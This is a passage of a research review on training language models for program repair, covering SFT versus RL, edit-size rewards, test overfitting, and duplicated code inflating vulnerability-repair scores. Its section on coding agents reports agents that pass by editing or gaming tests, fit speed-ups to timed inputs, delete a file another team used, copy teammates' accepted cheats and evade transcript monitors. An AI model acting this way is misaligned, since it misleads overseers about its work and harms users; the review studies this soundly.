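In the most recent reply, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data, since RL trains on many answers to each problem and SFT often on only one. They trained Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on twelve other reasoning benchmarks. With one correct answer per problem, SFT did worse than RL. With about 138,000 answers, as many as RL had used, SFT did about as well, even though some 98,000 of the answers were wrong. SFT on a mixture of 90% answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model did better than RL. As in Lin and colleagues' study, producing the best training data required running RL first.

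Answer format may account for part of the gap between SFT and RL in this study. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2% and the RL model 45.7%. SFT on one answer per problem from the larger model lowered the score to 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model was probably answering in a format the test did not accept.

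The new test in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment changed only the bugs, so a fixed prompt or answer format is unlikely to explain the drop in repair success. But the training data were similarly narrow. The right repair always undid one of the same 14 changes, so the model could succeed in training without a more general method. Training on more types of bug might help SFT, much as varied prompts did for Lin and colleagues, but Zhu and colleagues did not vary the number of types.

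Their rSFT result is good evidence that cross-entropy alone does not explain the poor performance on new bugs. rSFT used the same loss, learning rate and number of passes through the data as ordinary SFT, yet the model repaired 78.0% of the programs with new bugs. The main difference was the reference answers. If they came from the Qwen model itself, as is usual in rejection sampling, the model already assigned them fairly high probability and needed little change to fit them. Hou and colleagues similarly found that answers from a model close to the one in training transferred better than answers from a stronger but less similar one.

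RL still had the advantage in edit size, with about half of rSFT's excess on new bugs. Its use of 16 repairs per program does not fully explain this advantage. With eight repairs per program, the number of candidates available to rSFT, RL had an excess of 0.030 and a pass@1 of 76.3%.

### Planting misleading patterns

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted misleading patterns in the training answers instead of bugs in programs. They compared SFT with DPO and KTO, a method that learns from answers marked good or bad. One pattern added an irrelevant date to correct answers about a document. Another replaced correct answers with "no answer". The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of training examples, and the tests covered a wider range of questions.

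The table shows how accuracy changed between 10% and 90%, averaged over three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, certain common words in correct answers | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths, correct answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents, date in correct answers | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
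| Documents, answers only in the last 70% of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents, "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

No method was best everywhere, as SFT usually did better on documents and always did worse on maths. Most of the patterns did little harm, probably because an answer can contain an unnecessary date and still be correct. "No answer" is different because it replaces the answer. When it is the reference for 90% of the questions, a model that fits the training data well will usually give it. SFT lost 35.7 points in this case, far more than DPO or KTO.

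DPO and KTO may have picked up less of the misleading pattern because they changed the models less, rather than because they are better at ignoring such patterns. SFT made three passes through the data with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, while DPO and KTO made one pass with rates of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Shuieh and colleagues do not report scores for the models before training, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

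## Rewarding passed tests: large rewrites, deleted functions and cheating agents

Rewarding a model for passing tests removes the simplest shortcut in program repair, which is copying the buggy program, because an unchanged copy still fails. But a model can still pass by rewriting the whole program or deleting a feature that no test covers. Coding agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files over many steps, sometimes pass the tests without doing the task.

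### Correct repairs that rewrite the program

PRepair, from *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains models to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The researchers had each model plant bugs in correct programs. For every task they generated 32 versions, kept the four that differed most from each other, and discarded any that still passed the tests. This left about 10,000 buggy programs in Python and 11,000 in Verilog.

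The baseline is GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, with a reward for correctness only. The model writes eight repairs for each buggy program. Each repair gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 otherwise.

Ke and colleagues measure over-editing by counting the lines a repair inserts, deletes or replaces, and dividing that count by the length of the buggy program. They call the result the edit cost. Comments and spacing do not count as edits. Their main score, fix1@1, is the share of single attempts that pass the tests with an edit cost no higher than the reference repair's. A looser version, fix2@1, allows up to twice the reference repair's edit cost.

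The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The last column divides fix1@1 by pass@1.

| Test set | Reward in training | Pass@1 | fix1@1 | Share of working repairs that were minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verilog | No training | 57.36% | 36.70% | 64% |
| | Correctness only | 68.37% | 8.49% | 12% |
| | Correctness and edit size | 68.66% | 68.11% | 99% |
| Python | No training | 86.28% | 60.67% | 70% |
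| | Correctness only | 89.82% | 47.44% | 53% |
| | Correctness and edit size | 91.19% | 81.62% | 90% |

On Verilog, the correctness-only reward gave no credit for copying and raised pass@1 by 11 points, but the model began making large rewrites instead. Minimal repairs nearly disappeared, and about two thirds of the working repairs changed more than twice as many lines as the reference did.

The prompt includes a description of the problem as well as the buggy program, so a model can pass the tests by writing a new program from the description and largely ignoring the old one. In one example, a function was supposed to round halves away from zero, but it rounded 14.5 down to 14. The model with the edit-size reward fixed the bug by swapping two function calls. The model rewarded only for correctness wrote a shorter function from scratch, which rounded −14.5 to −14 instead of −15.

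Rewriting also transferred badly to another language. When Ke and colleagues trained a model on Python with the correctness-only reward and tested it on Verilog, pass@1 fell from 57.12% to 48.81% and fix1@1 from 36.38% to 10.88%. With the edit-size reward, pass@1 on Verilog stayed stable and fix1@1 rose. Forgetting Verilog is unlikely to explain the drop, since both versions trained on the same Python data for the same number of steps. A model that rewrites has to produce a whole program in a language it may know less well, instead of just finding and fixing the bug in the existing code.

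### A penalty for large edits

The edit-aware reward starts from the same test results. If fewer than 80% of the repairs for a program pass, the rewards stay at 1 and 0, so the model can first learn to fix the bug at all. If at least 80% pass (seven of the eight), each passing repair $i$ gets a penalty based on its edit cost $D_i$:

$$P_i = \sigma\left(\frac{D_i - \text{mean}(D)}{\text{std}(D)}\right)$$

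The mean and standard deviation cover only the passing repairs, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A repair of average size gets a penalty of 0.5. The reward for a passing repair is then

$$r_i = 1 - 0.05\,P_i$$

and a failing repair still gets 0. A working repair therefore always earns at least 0.95, whereas under the reward used by Zhu and colleagues a very large one could score below a broken one. The method also needs no reference repair, because it compares the model's repairs only with each other.

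Even a maximum penalty of 0.05 can strongly affect training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight repairs pass, four with small edits and four with large ones. Under the correctness-only reward, all eight get 1 and the model learns nothing from them. With the penalty, the rewards are about 0.987 and 0.963, and after the division the small edits score +1 and the large ones −1. They would get the same scores if the four large edits had failed the tests, because the division cancels the factor of 0.05.

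If one of the eight repairs fails, its reward of 0 accounts for most of the standard deviation, and the gap between small and large edits shrinks from 2 to about 0.07. The penalty therefore mainly affects bugs that the model already repairs reliably.

This may explain why the 80% threshold made so little difference. When Ke and colleagues applied the penalty to every group, pass@1 on Python was 90.73% and fix1@1 was 81.74%, almost the same as with the threshold. This gives little support to their warning that a low threshold makes the model neglect correctness. Raising the penalty factor from 0.05 to 0.25 did more harm, lowering pass@1 to 88.78% and fix1@1 to 77.93%.

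On Verilog, 99% of the 7-billion-parameter model's working repairs were minimal, but this is an in-domain result, because the test and training programs came from the same collection and both had planted bugs. The 3-billion-parameter model gained much less on Verilog, and its fix1@1 rose only from 34.08% to 37.40%. It repaired only about half of the bugs, so perhaps too few of its groups reached the threshold.

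The larger model doesn't seem to have learned to repair many new bugs in Verilog with either reward. Its pass@10 was 72.67% before training, 72.89% with the correctness-only reward and 72.75% with the edit-aware one. As with PAFT's token weights, training mainly made the model more reliable on bugs it could already repair within ten attempts. For the smaller model on Python, edit-aware training raised pass@1 from 53.78% to 79.05% but lowered pass@10 from 86.48% to 81.09%, so its ten attempts became much more alike.

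Besides being easier to review, small edits can be faster to generate. Some systems use the buggy program as a draft, so the model only has to check the unchanged stretches. On Verilog, edit-aware training raised the speed from 24.3 to 28.2 tokens per second, while correctness-only training lowered it to 15.9.

### Patches fitted to their tests

Researchers ran into the limits of test-based rewards well before they used language models for repair. GenProg, an early repair system, makes random changes to a buggy program and runs each variant against a set of tests. The more tests a variant passes, the more likely GenProg is to change it further. In *Automatic Programming*, Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024) describe the main danger of such searches as overfitting, where a repair passes the given tests but fails others.

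*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes a case in which GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers in the wrong order.

If the test also checks the length of the output, a program could still pass by repeating one number. The table shows three possible outputs for the input 3, 1, 2.

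| Output | In order | Right length | Same numbers as the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The program has to sort only when the third check is combined with the first. A human programmer would hardly need the third check, because nobody trying to write a sorting program would return an empty list.

In another anecdote, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One variant deleted those files, after which every variant got a perfect score. In a third anecdote, researchers limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. In each case, the researchers could stop the behaviour by changing the score or forbidding certain actions.

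Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined how often this happens with real software. They checked the published patches that GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, had generated to fix bugs in large C programs. They also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early.

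| System | Bugs attempted | Reported as repaired | Bugs with a patch that passes the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | | 27 | 3 |

The first fall, from 55 to 18 for GenProg, came from faulty test scripts. Many checked only that a program finished without reporting an error, and ignored its output. The second fall, from 18 to 2, came from overfitting. Of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass the tests, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion or an early exit. Kali could therefore match the more elaborate systems even though the only program logic it could add was an early return.

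Deleting a feature passes the tests when one test exposes a bug in it and no other test uses it. For example, the image library libtiff had a faulty check for integer overflow (a number becoming too large for its storage). One test triggered the check wrongly, but no test required it to fire correctly. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress non-empty files.

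The scoring also gave the search little guidance. For most of the 105 bugs, the unrepaired program failed only one test, so it already had a nearly perfect score, much as a copying model has nearly perfect token accuracy. A variant that came close to a proper fix would usually score no better than the original program.

Better tests did not lead GenProg to better repairs. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched wrongly. It produced 13 new patches for two of those bugs, all wrong. After they added tests for those patches too, it produced none.

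One reason is that GenProg could seldom have written the right patch. A later system called SPR searched a wider range of changes, which included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs. GenProg could have produced only three of those patches. Even tests that reject every wrong patch can't help a system find a correct one if its search doesn't include it. Prophet, which learned from successful human patches how to rank the candidates, repaired 14 of the bugs correctly.

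GenProg's deletions broke the software, whereas the rewrites by PRepair's correctness-only model were mostly a burden for reviewers. The model could write working programs, and the HumanEvalFix tests that Ke and colleagues used for Python are for short functions with clear descriptions.

### Coding agents that pass without solving the task

Current coding agents have far more freedom than GenProg had, since they can often read and edit the tests. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, which is close to specification gaming. Applying this definition requires deciding what the intent was, and both human reviewers and language-model judges can get this wrong.

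*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the problem by using tasks that have no legitimate solution. It changes the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, and instructs agents to follow the description. A correct program fails these tests, so an agent can pass only by cheating. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong result, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both the right result and a wrong one.

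Some of the tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, and others from LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. An agent working in a large project might mistake a single altered test for the real requirement, which could explain part of the 76%. That mistake is a less likely explanation for the 54%, because the contradiction is visible in the tests.

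The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated on LiveCodeBench. When simply asked to implement the description and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, both cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting tasks. With a stricter prompt to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%, with no significant change in their scores on the original tasks. On SWE-bench, the stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

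Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a human worked better there. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks, since agents use tests to find their own mistakes. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average score on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

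Agents also take shortcuts on tasks that have a proper solution. In *SWE-FFICIENCY*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a slow piece of code and the Python library it relied on, and asked them to make the code run faster without breaking the library's tests. Human experts had already sped up each of the 498 examples. The score is the agent's speed-up divided by the expert's, so an agent that makes the code 1.2 times as fast scores 0.24 if the expert made it five times as fast.

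The best of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.225, although it beat the expert on 43% of the tasks. The average can be this low because the benchmark uses the harmonic mean, which gives the worst results the most influence. Agents often added a fast route for special cases, while experts made the underlying computation more efficient. On one task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sped up only the case in which no data were missing and made the code 2.3 times as fast, compared with 20.5 times for the expert's version.

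Some patches were fitted to the timed code as closely as GenProg's were to its tests. They relied on details such as the shape of that code's data, so the speed-up would have disappeared with a slightly different input. In the worst cases, they removed behaviour that the timed code did not need but other users of the library did. Many patches failed the library's tests, from 9% of Claude Opus 4.5's to 45% of GPT-5 mini's, but a patch that is correct and fast only for the measured input can pass both the tests and the timing. While developing the benchmark, Ma and colleagues also had to add safeguards against agents that exploited the measurement.

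More recent models vary widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had 8.0% and 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the other end of the range, with 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

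The tracker defines cheating more broadly than *ImpossibleBench* does. It also counts reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-5's 76% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% do not measure progress between the two models, because the definitions differ and one figure comes from impossible tasks while the other comes from ordinary ones. The gap between the Gemini models is more informative, since both were tested on the same tasks.

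Measured cheating rates can also be low because some cheating goes undetected. Zhong and colleagues found that language models monitoring the agents' transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds for this reason.

Extra tests may not help much. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and that adding tests hidden from the agent improved detection very little. Qi and colleagues exposed every wrong patch with a test, but they wrote those tests after studying the patches.

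### From training to use

Cheating during training and cheating in use need different remedies. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as a problem of reinforcement learning. A habit that is rewarded on one training task can reappear on others, as rewriting did when Ke and colleagues moved their model from Python to Verilog. The remedy for cheating during training is a better reward or better training tasks.

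*ImpossibleBench* and Gray Swan's tracker evaluate models after training, when their parameters no longer change. Developers can still reduce cheating by changing a model's instructions or its access to the tests, or by giving it an option to stop. But neither evaluation shows where the tendency to cheat came from. The agent may have learned in training to pass tests by any means, or it may be responding to a prompt that makes passing sound like the goal.

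Some evidence suggests that cheating learned in training spreads to other tasks. An August 2026 Anthropic study, mentioned in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 generated tasks to study whether the effect of supervised fine-tuning on minor cheating carries over to unfamiliar tasks with higher stakes, and according to its title, it does.

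Cheating can also spread between agents without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

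Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on new tasks. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, so rejection gave only partial protection. A benchmark that starts every agent with an empty record could therefore underestimate how often the same model cheats when it works alongside others.

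## Security repair models: scores raised by duplicated code and surface features

A repair model can also succeed by recalling a fix from its training data if the test set contains the same or very similar code. In *Rethinking the Capability of Fine-Tuned Language Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Han, Kwak and colleagues (2026) looked for this in three models that repair security vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker can exploit.

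All three models work on single functions in C or C++. VulRepair is a fine-tuned CodeT5. *Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced VulMaster, which also builds on CodeT5 but can read longer functions and gets extra information, such as example fixes for the same type of vulnerability. VulAdvisor's input includes a suggested fix in plain English, and Han and colleagues gave it the reference suggestions. The models write only the edit and a little context, so they gain little by repeating the input.

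Han and colleagues rewrote the test programs without changing their behaviour, split the data by date, and ran the models' patches on a new benchmark.

| | VulRepair | VulMaster | VulAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, original test | 18.30% | 20.47% | 23.33% |
| Exact match, average over nine harmless rewrites | 13.6% | 15.1% | 17.1% |
| Exact match, data split by date | 4.96% | 5.15% | Not tested |
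| Vulnerabilities repaired on the new benchmark | 4 of 70 | 15 of 70 | 5 of 70 |

### Why loss and exact match can rise together

The training curves gave an early sign of trouble. All three models eventually matched more than 70% of the references in the training data, but far fewer in the validation data, which developers hold back to decide when to stop training. Loss on the validation data began to rise within the first five passes through the training data, while exact match on the validation data kept improving.

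Exact match and validation loss can rise together because exact match depends only on whether the right answer is the model's most probable one, while the loss depends on how much probability the model gives it. Suppose that each repair depends on one decisive token, and that a fifth of the validation programs closely resemble training programs. Early in training, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.4 in the familiar programs and 0.1 in the others, and some wrong token always has a higher probability. Exact match is 0% and the average loss is 2.03. Later, the right token's probability is 0.99 in the familiar programs and 0.01 in the others. Exact match has risen to 20%, but the average loss has risen to 3.69 because the right token has become much less probable in the unfamiliar programs.

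Han and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that the training and validation sets overlap. It isn't proof, since an overconfident model can show the same pattern without any overlap. But the results after they removed the overlap fit their explanation. Exact match on the validation data peaked after eight passes for VulRepair and four for VulMaster, then fell as the training loss approached zero.

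### Fixes from the same commit

Zhou and colleagues had already removed duplicates, about 60% of the pairs, from the data that VulRepair and VulMaster use. The remaining overlap came from commits, the sets of changes that developers save together. A commit often applies nearly the same fix to several functions, and a random split can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Of VulRepair's 295 exact matches, 253 (86%) came from a commit that also had a function in the training set, as did 291 of VulMaster's 330 (88%).

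These percentages would be easier to interpret if Han and colleagues had also reported the share of all test programs that had a commit in common with the training set. If most test programs did, most successes would too, even if the overlap had not helped.

Splitting by date is a more direct test. Han and colleagues trained the models on older fixes and tested them on newer ones, keeping the size of each set the same. Exact match fell by about three quarters for both models. BLEU fell much less, from 56.60 to 46.50 for VulRepair. The researchers could not include VulAdvisor because its dataset does not record commits.

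In the new split, the test programs no longer shared commits with the training data, but they were also newer. Newer code may come from different projects or contain different kinds of vulnerability, though it isn't necessarily harder. On *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting vulnerabilities in Java, the four strongest commercial models did better on programs that could not have been in their training data, apparently because the older programs were harder.

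### Removing duplicates without changing the dates

To separate the effect of duplication from that of time, Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, removed exact duplicates from VulRepair's original dataset without re-splitting it by date. The dataset merges BigVul and CVEfixes, which draw on the same public vulnerability records. After removing repeats within each split, they found that 796 of the 1,615 remaining test programs were also in the training set.

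VulRepair's exact match was 40.42% on the original data, where some programs appeared in both the training and test sets. It fell to 13.17% when Yadav and Wilson removed those programs from the test set, and to 8.91% when they removed them from the training set instead, which also reduced the amount of training data. Each figure is an average over six random seeds, because the score could vary by a factor of more than 1.5 between seeds.

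By a rough estimate, VulRepair solved the shared programs, the duplicates, at about five times the rate of the unshared ones. If it solved 13.17% of the unshared programs and 40.42% overall, it must have solved about 68% of the shared ones.

Duplicates also affected which model looked best. UniXcoder, another model pretrained on code, scored slightly higher than VulRepair on the original data, at 40.96%. After the shared programs were removed from the training set, it scored 4.82%, about half of VulRepair's score.

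Splitting the data by project also supports the view that shared code matters more than age. *SeCuRepair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put all functions from each project in the same part of the data, without sorting by date. For VulMaster, CodeT5 and a third model, exact match was 88–90% lower than with a random split. This test may be too strict for a tool used within one project, because developers could legitimately train it on the project's earlier fixes. A cleaner version of Han and colleagues' experiment would keep the random split but put all functions from the same commit in the same part of the data.

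Part of the drop may occur because a model without duplicates to draw on can find a valid repair but write it differently from the reference, which exact match counts as wrong. In about 70% of the pairs in VulMaster's dataset, the reference fix uses a variable or function defined outside the input. For example, one fix compared a value with `JPC_MAXBANDS`, a constant from another file. VulMaster used the number 128 instead, which Han and colleagues consider reasonable but exact match rejects. A related fix in the training data can supply such a name. Yadav and Wilson first noticed the duplicates because models were writing repairs that required information found only in the fixed code.

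### An older problem in machine learning for code

Researchers knew that duplicated code could raise scores before they fine-tuned language models for vulnerability repair. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) measured duplication in ten datasets used to train models of code. The share of duplicate files ranged from 4.7% in a small Java collection to 68.7% in Concode, a collection of single Java methods. The datasets' creators had already tried to remove exact copies, but many near-copies remained, such as different versions of the same file. Allamanis found them by comparing the names and constants in each pair of files.

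If a share $d$ of a dataset consists of repeats, the measured score is

$$\hat f = (1-d)\,\bar f + d\,\beta$$

where $\bar f$ is the score with each program counted once and $\beta$ is the average score on the extra copies. The estimate of 68% for VulRepair uses the same kind of weighted average, with programs from the training set in place of extra copies.

Allamanis also compared scores with and without the test programs that had duplicates in the training data. Within each row below, the trained model is the same and only the test set differs.

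| Task | With duplicates | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token, all tokens | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Predicting the next token, names only | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Naming variables | 55.04% | 34.44% |
| Naming methods (F1 score) | 50.98% | 44.71% |

Duplicates helped most with names, which are rare and hard to guess, so a model benefits from having seen the same file. They helped less with punctuation and keywords, which are easy to predict in any program. An exact match in vulnerability repair requires every name to be right, which may be why duplicates raised the exact-match score much more than BLEU.

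Allamanis also gave a simple model more capacity and found that duplicates inflated its score more. But models with more capacity do not always gain more from duplicates. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani (2026) removed duplicates from a dataset for detecting passwords and other secrets in code. An LSTM's score fell from 0.92 to 0.77 (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), while the score of GraphCodeBERT, a pretrained transformer, fell by only 7%.

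Allamanis recommended removing near-duplicates, splitting by project where possible, and including a baseline that looks up the most similar training example. If the lookup does well, duplicates are a likely reason. Allamanis also warned that splitting by date is not enough, because developers copy old code into new files. Duplicates remained a problem despite these warnings. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) examined seven vulnerability datasets and found that 53.99% of the pairs in CVEfixes were duplicates.

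### Rewriting programs without changing what they do

A model that understands a vulnerability should repair it whatever the variables are called. Han and colleagues tested this with nine rewrites that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Four of them gave the parameters random names, renamed the function, reordered the parameters, or moved the body into a separate function. Another four added a comment, code that never runs, a call to an extra function, or a piece of training code as a comment. The ninth applied one of these eight changes, chosen at random, to each program.

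Exact match fell for every model under every rewrite. Han and colleagues report an average drop of 4.0%, but in their detailed results the drops range from 3.60 to 8.09 percentage points and average 5.4. In relative terms, the models lost about 26% of their exact matches. Renaming the parameters had the largest effect, with VulRepair and VulAdvisor losing about 35% of their matches and VulMaster losing 39%.

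Because the training data stayed the same, the drop must come from the changed text. But a drop doesn't always mean that a model relied on a shortcut. Random names, like CodeXGLUE's placeholders, remove information that a human reader would use too. Adding a comment lowered VulRepair's score by 3.60 points and VulMaster's by 4.28, but their training data contained no comments, so the models may not have learned to handle them. Rewrites that lengthen a program could also push it past VulRepair's limit of 512 tokens. The limit is probably not the main cause, since VulMaster can read longer functions and lost more points than VulRepair under every rewrite.

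Harmless rewrites are also a weak test for duplication, because a model can evidently still produce a familiar fix when the code is slightly altered. After the rewrites, VulRepair produced on average about 74% as many exact matches as before, although only 14% of its original matches came from commits with no function in the training set. Unless the rewrites helped it solve many new programs, most of the original matches that shared a commit with the training data must have survived.

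Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026), in *Consistent or Sensitive?*, used similar rewrites to test models that revise Java methods after code review. They started with 2,032 methods that at least one of five models had revised correctly, and tested each model on rewritten versions of the methods it had solved. The table shows the largest drop in exact match from any one rewrite.

| Model | Fine-tuned for code revision | Largest drop |
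|---|---|---|
| T5-small | Yes | 34.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | Yes | 45.3% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | No | 27.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 39.0% |

The three general-purpose models also lost many of their correct answers, so fine-tuning on a narrow task cannot be the only cause. But some drop was likely, because the test started with only correct answers and so could not count cases in which a rewrite helps.

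For the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, swapping the two branches of each `if` statement and reversing the condition lowered exact match by 45.2%, while giving variables random names lowered it by only 8.4%. Rewrites did more harm near the code that the reviewer had commented on. The odds of an exact match were about half as high for a rewrite entirely within that code as for one earlier in the method.

Many of these failures still contained the requested change. Pirouzkhah and colleagues also used a more lenient score, which accepts answers that make every edit in the reference even if they change something else. When a rewrite stored a return value in an extra variable before returning it, T5's exact match fell by 33.3%, but the lenient score fell by only 4.0%. T5 may have removed the unneeded variable, which exact match counts as an error because the reference keeps it. Such over-editing is a fault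 in a revision tool, but a different one from failing to make the requested change. Some of the drop that Han and colleagues measured could have a similar cause.

Yang and colleagues kept the code natural by choosing sensible new names, such as `size` for `len`. After the renaming, existing models failed on 40–70% of ten vulnerabilities they had previously repaired correctly. In one case, VulMaster had added the right check on a variable called `plenbytes`, but it inserted an irrelevant function call when the variable was renamed `nbytes`. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but this example suggests that the original repair was not based on why the check was necessary.

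Yang and colleagues built their own system, SeCuRepair, by first training a model to explain each vulnerability before repairing it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward patches for resembling the reference in wording, syntax, data flow and control flow. When they gave one variable in each program a random name, SeCuRepair's CodeBLEU score fell by 3.39%, compared with 14.75% for VulMaster. SeCuRepair's base model, Qwen2.5-7B, is also newer and larger than VulMaster's, so the reward may not explain SeCuRepair's advantage.

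### Running the patches

Han and colleagues' benchmark, L-AVRBench, contains 70 vulnerabilities from 15 open-source projects. Each comes with an input that triggers the vulnerability and with the project's ordinary tests. A patch has to stop the attack and pass those tests, but it isn't compared with a reference patch. The researchers removed these vulnerabilities from the training data and retrained the models to include more context in their answers, so that a program could locate each edit. These changes lowered exact match on the original test by about two to three points.

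Each model had 36 attempts at each vulnerability. Of the 7,560 patches, 131 passed both kinds of test, and only four of those were identical to the reference. Exact match would have missed nearly all the working patches. BLEU and CodeBLEU were also little help, because passing and failing patches had heavily overlapping scores.

VulAdvisor's patches passed the ordinary tests for 46 vulnerabilities but stopped the attack for only nine, and did both for five. On the ordinary tests alone, it would have looked like the best of the three models. Passing those tests is weak evidence of security, because the vulnerable program would usually pass them unchanged.

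Even passing both kinds of test did not guarantee a good repair. Han and colleagues read all 131 patches and judged the best one for each model and vulnerability. Only six of the 24 apparent successes were reasonable, four from VulMaster and two from VulRepair. About half removed the vulnerability but broke something the tests did not cover, much like the deletions Qi and colleagues found in GenProg's patches.

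The low scores show that these models can repair few new vulnerabilities, but not why. The models may have memorised training examples, the function alone may not contain enough information, or a model of this size may be unable to work out the fix. The scores may still be slightly too high, because removing the benchmark's vulnerabilities from the training data may leave similar fixes from the same projects.

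### When the model already knows the training data

The same code can also appear in both a model's general training data and its fine-tuning data. *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes fine-tuning less effective. If a model has already memorised many of the examples, it can lower the loss on them without learning anything that applies to new problems.

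The memorisation measure is the average loss on the 20% of tokens in each example to which the model assigned the lowest probability. A low value means that the model predicted even these tokens well. Before any fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder-7B had low values on OriGen, a set of about 222,000 Verilog examples. Its values were much higher on biographies of invented authors, which could not have been in its training data. This comparison is not entirely fair, because code is repetitive and a model can often predict it without having memorised it.

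More convincingly, removing the 10% of examples that looked most memorised from the fine-tuning data substantially raised pass@1 on both parts of a Verilog benchmark. However, those examples may simply have been the easiest, so the model had little to learn from them. TrimSFT gives less weight to very easy tokens for a similar reason.

Choosing how many examples to remove requires repeated training runs, so Wang and colleagues propose an information bottleneck instead. It adds a small network that turns the model's internal representation $h$ of the input into a noisy summary $z$. The training loss for an input with reference answer $y$ becomes

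$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid h)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\log p(y\mid z)\right]$$

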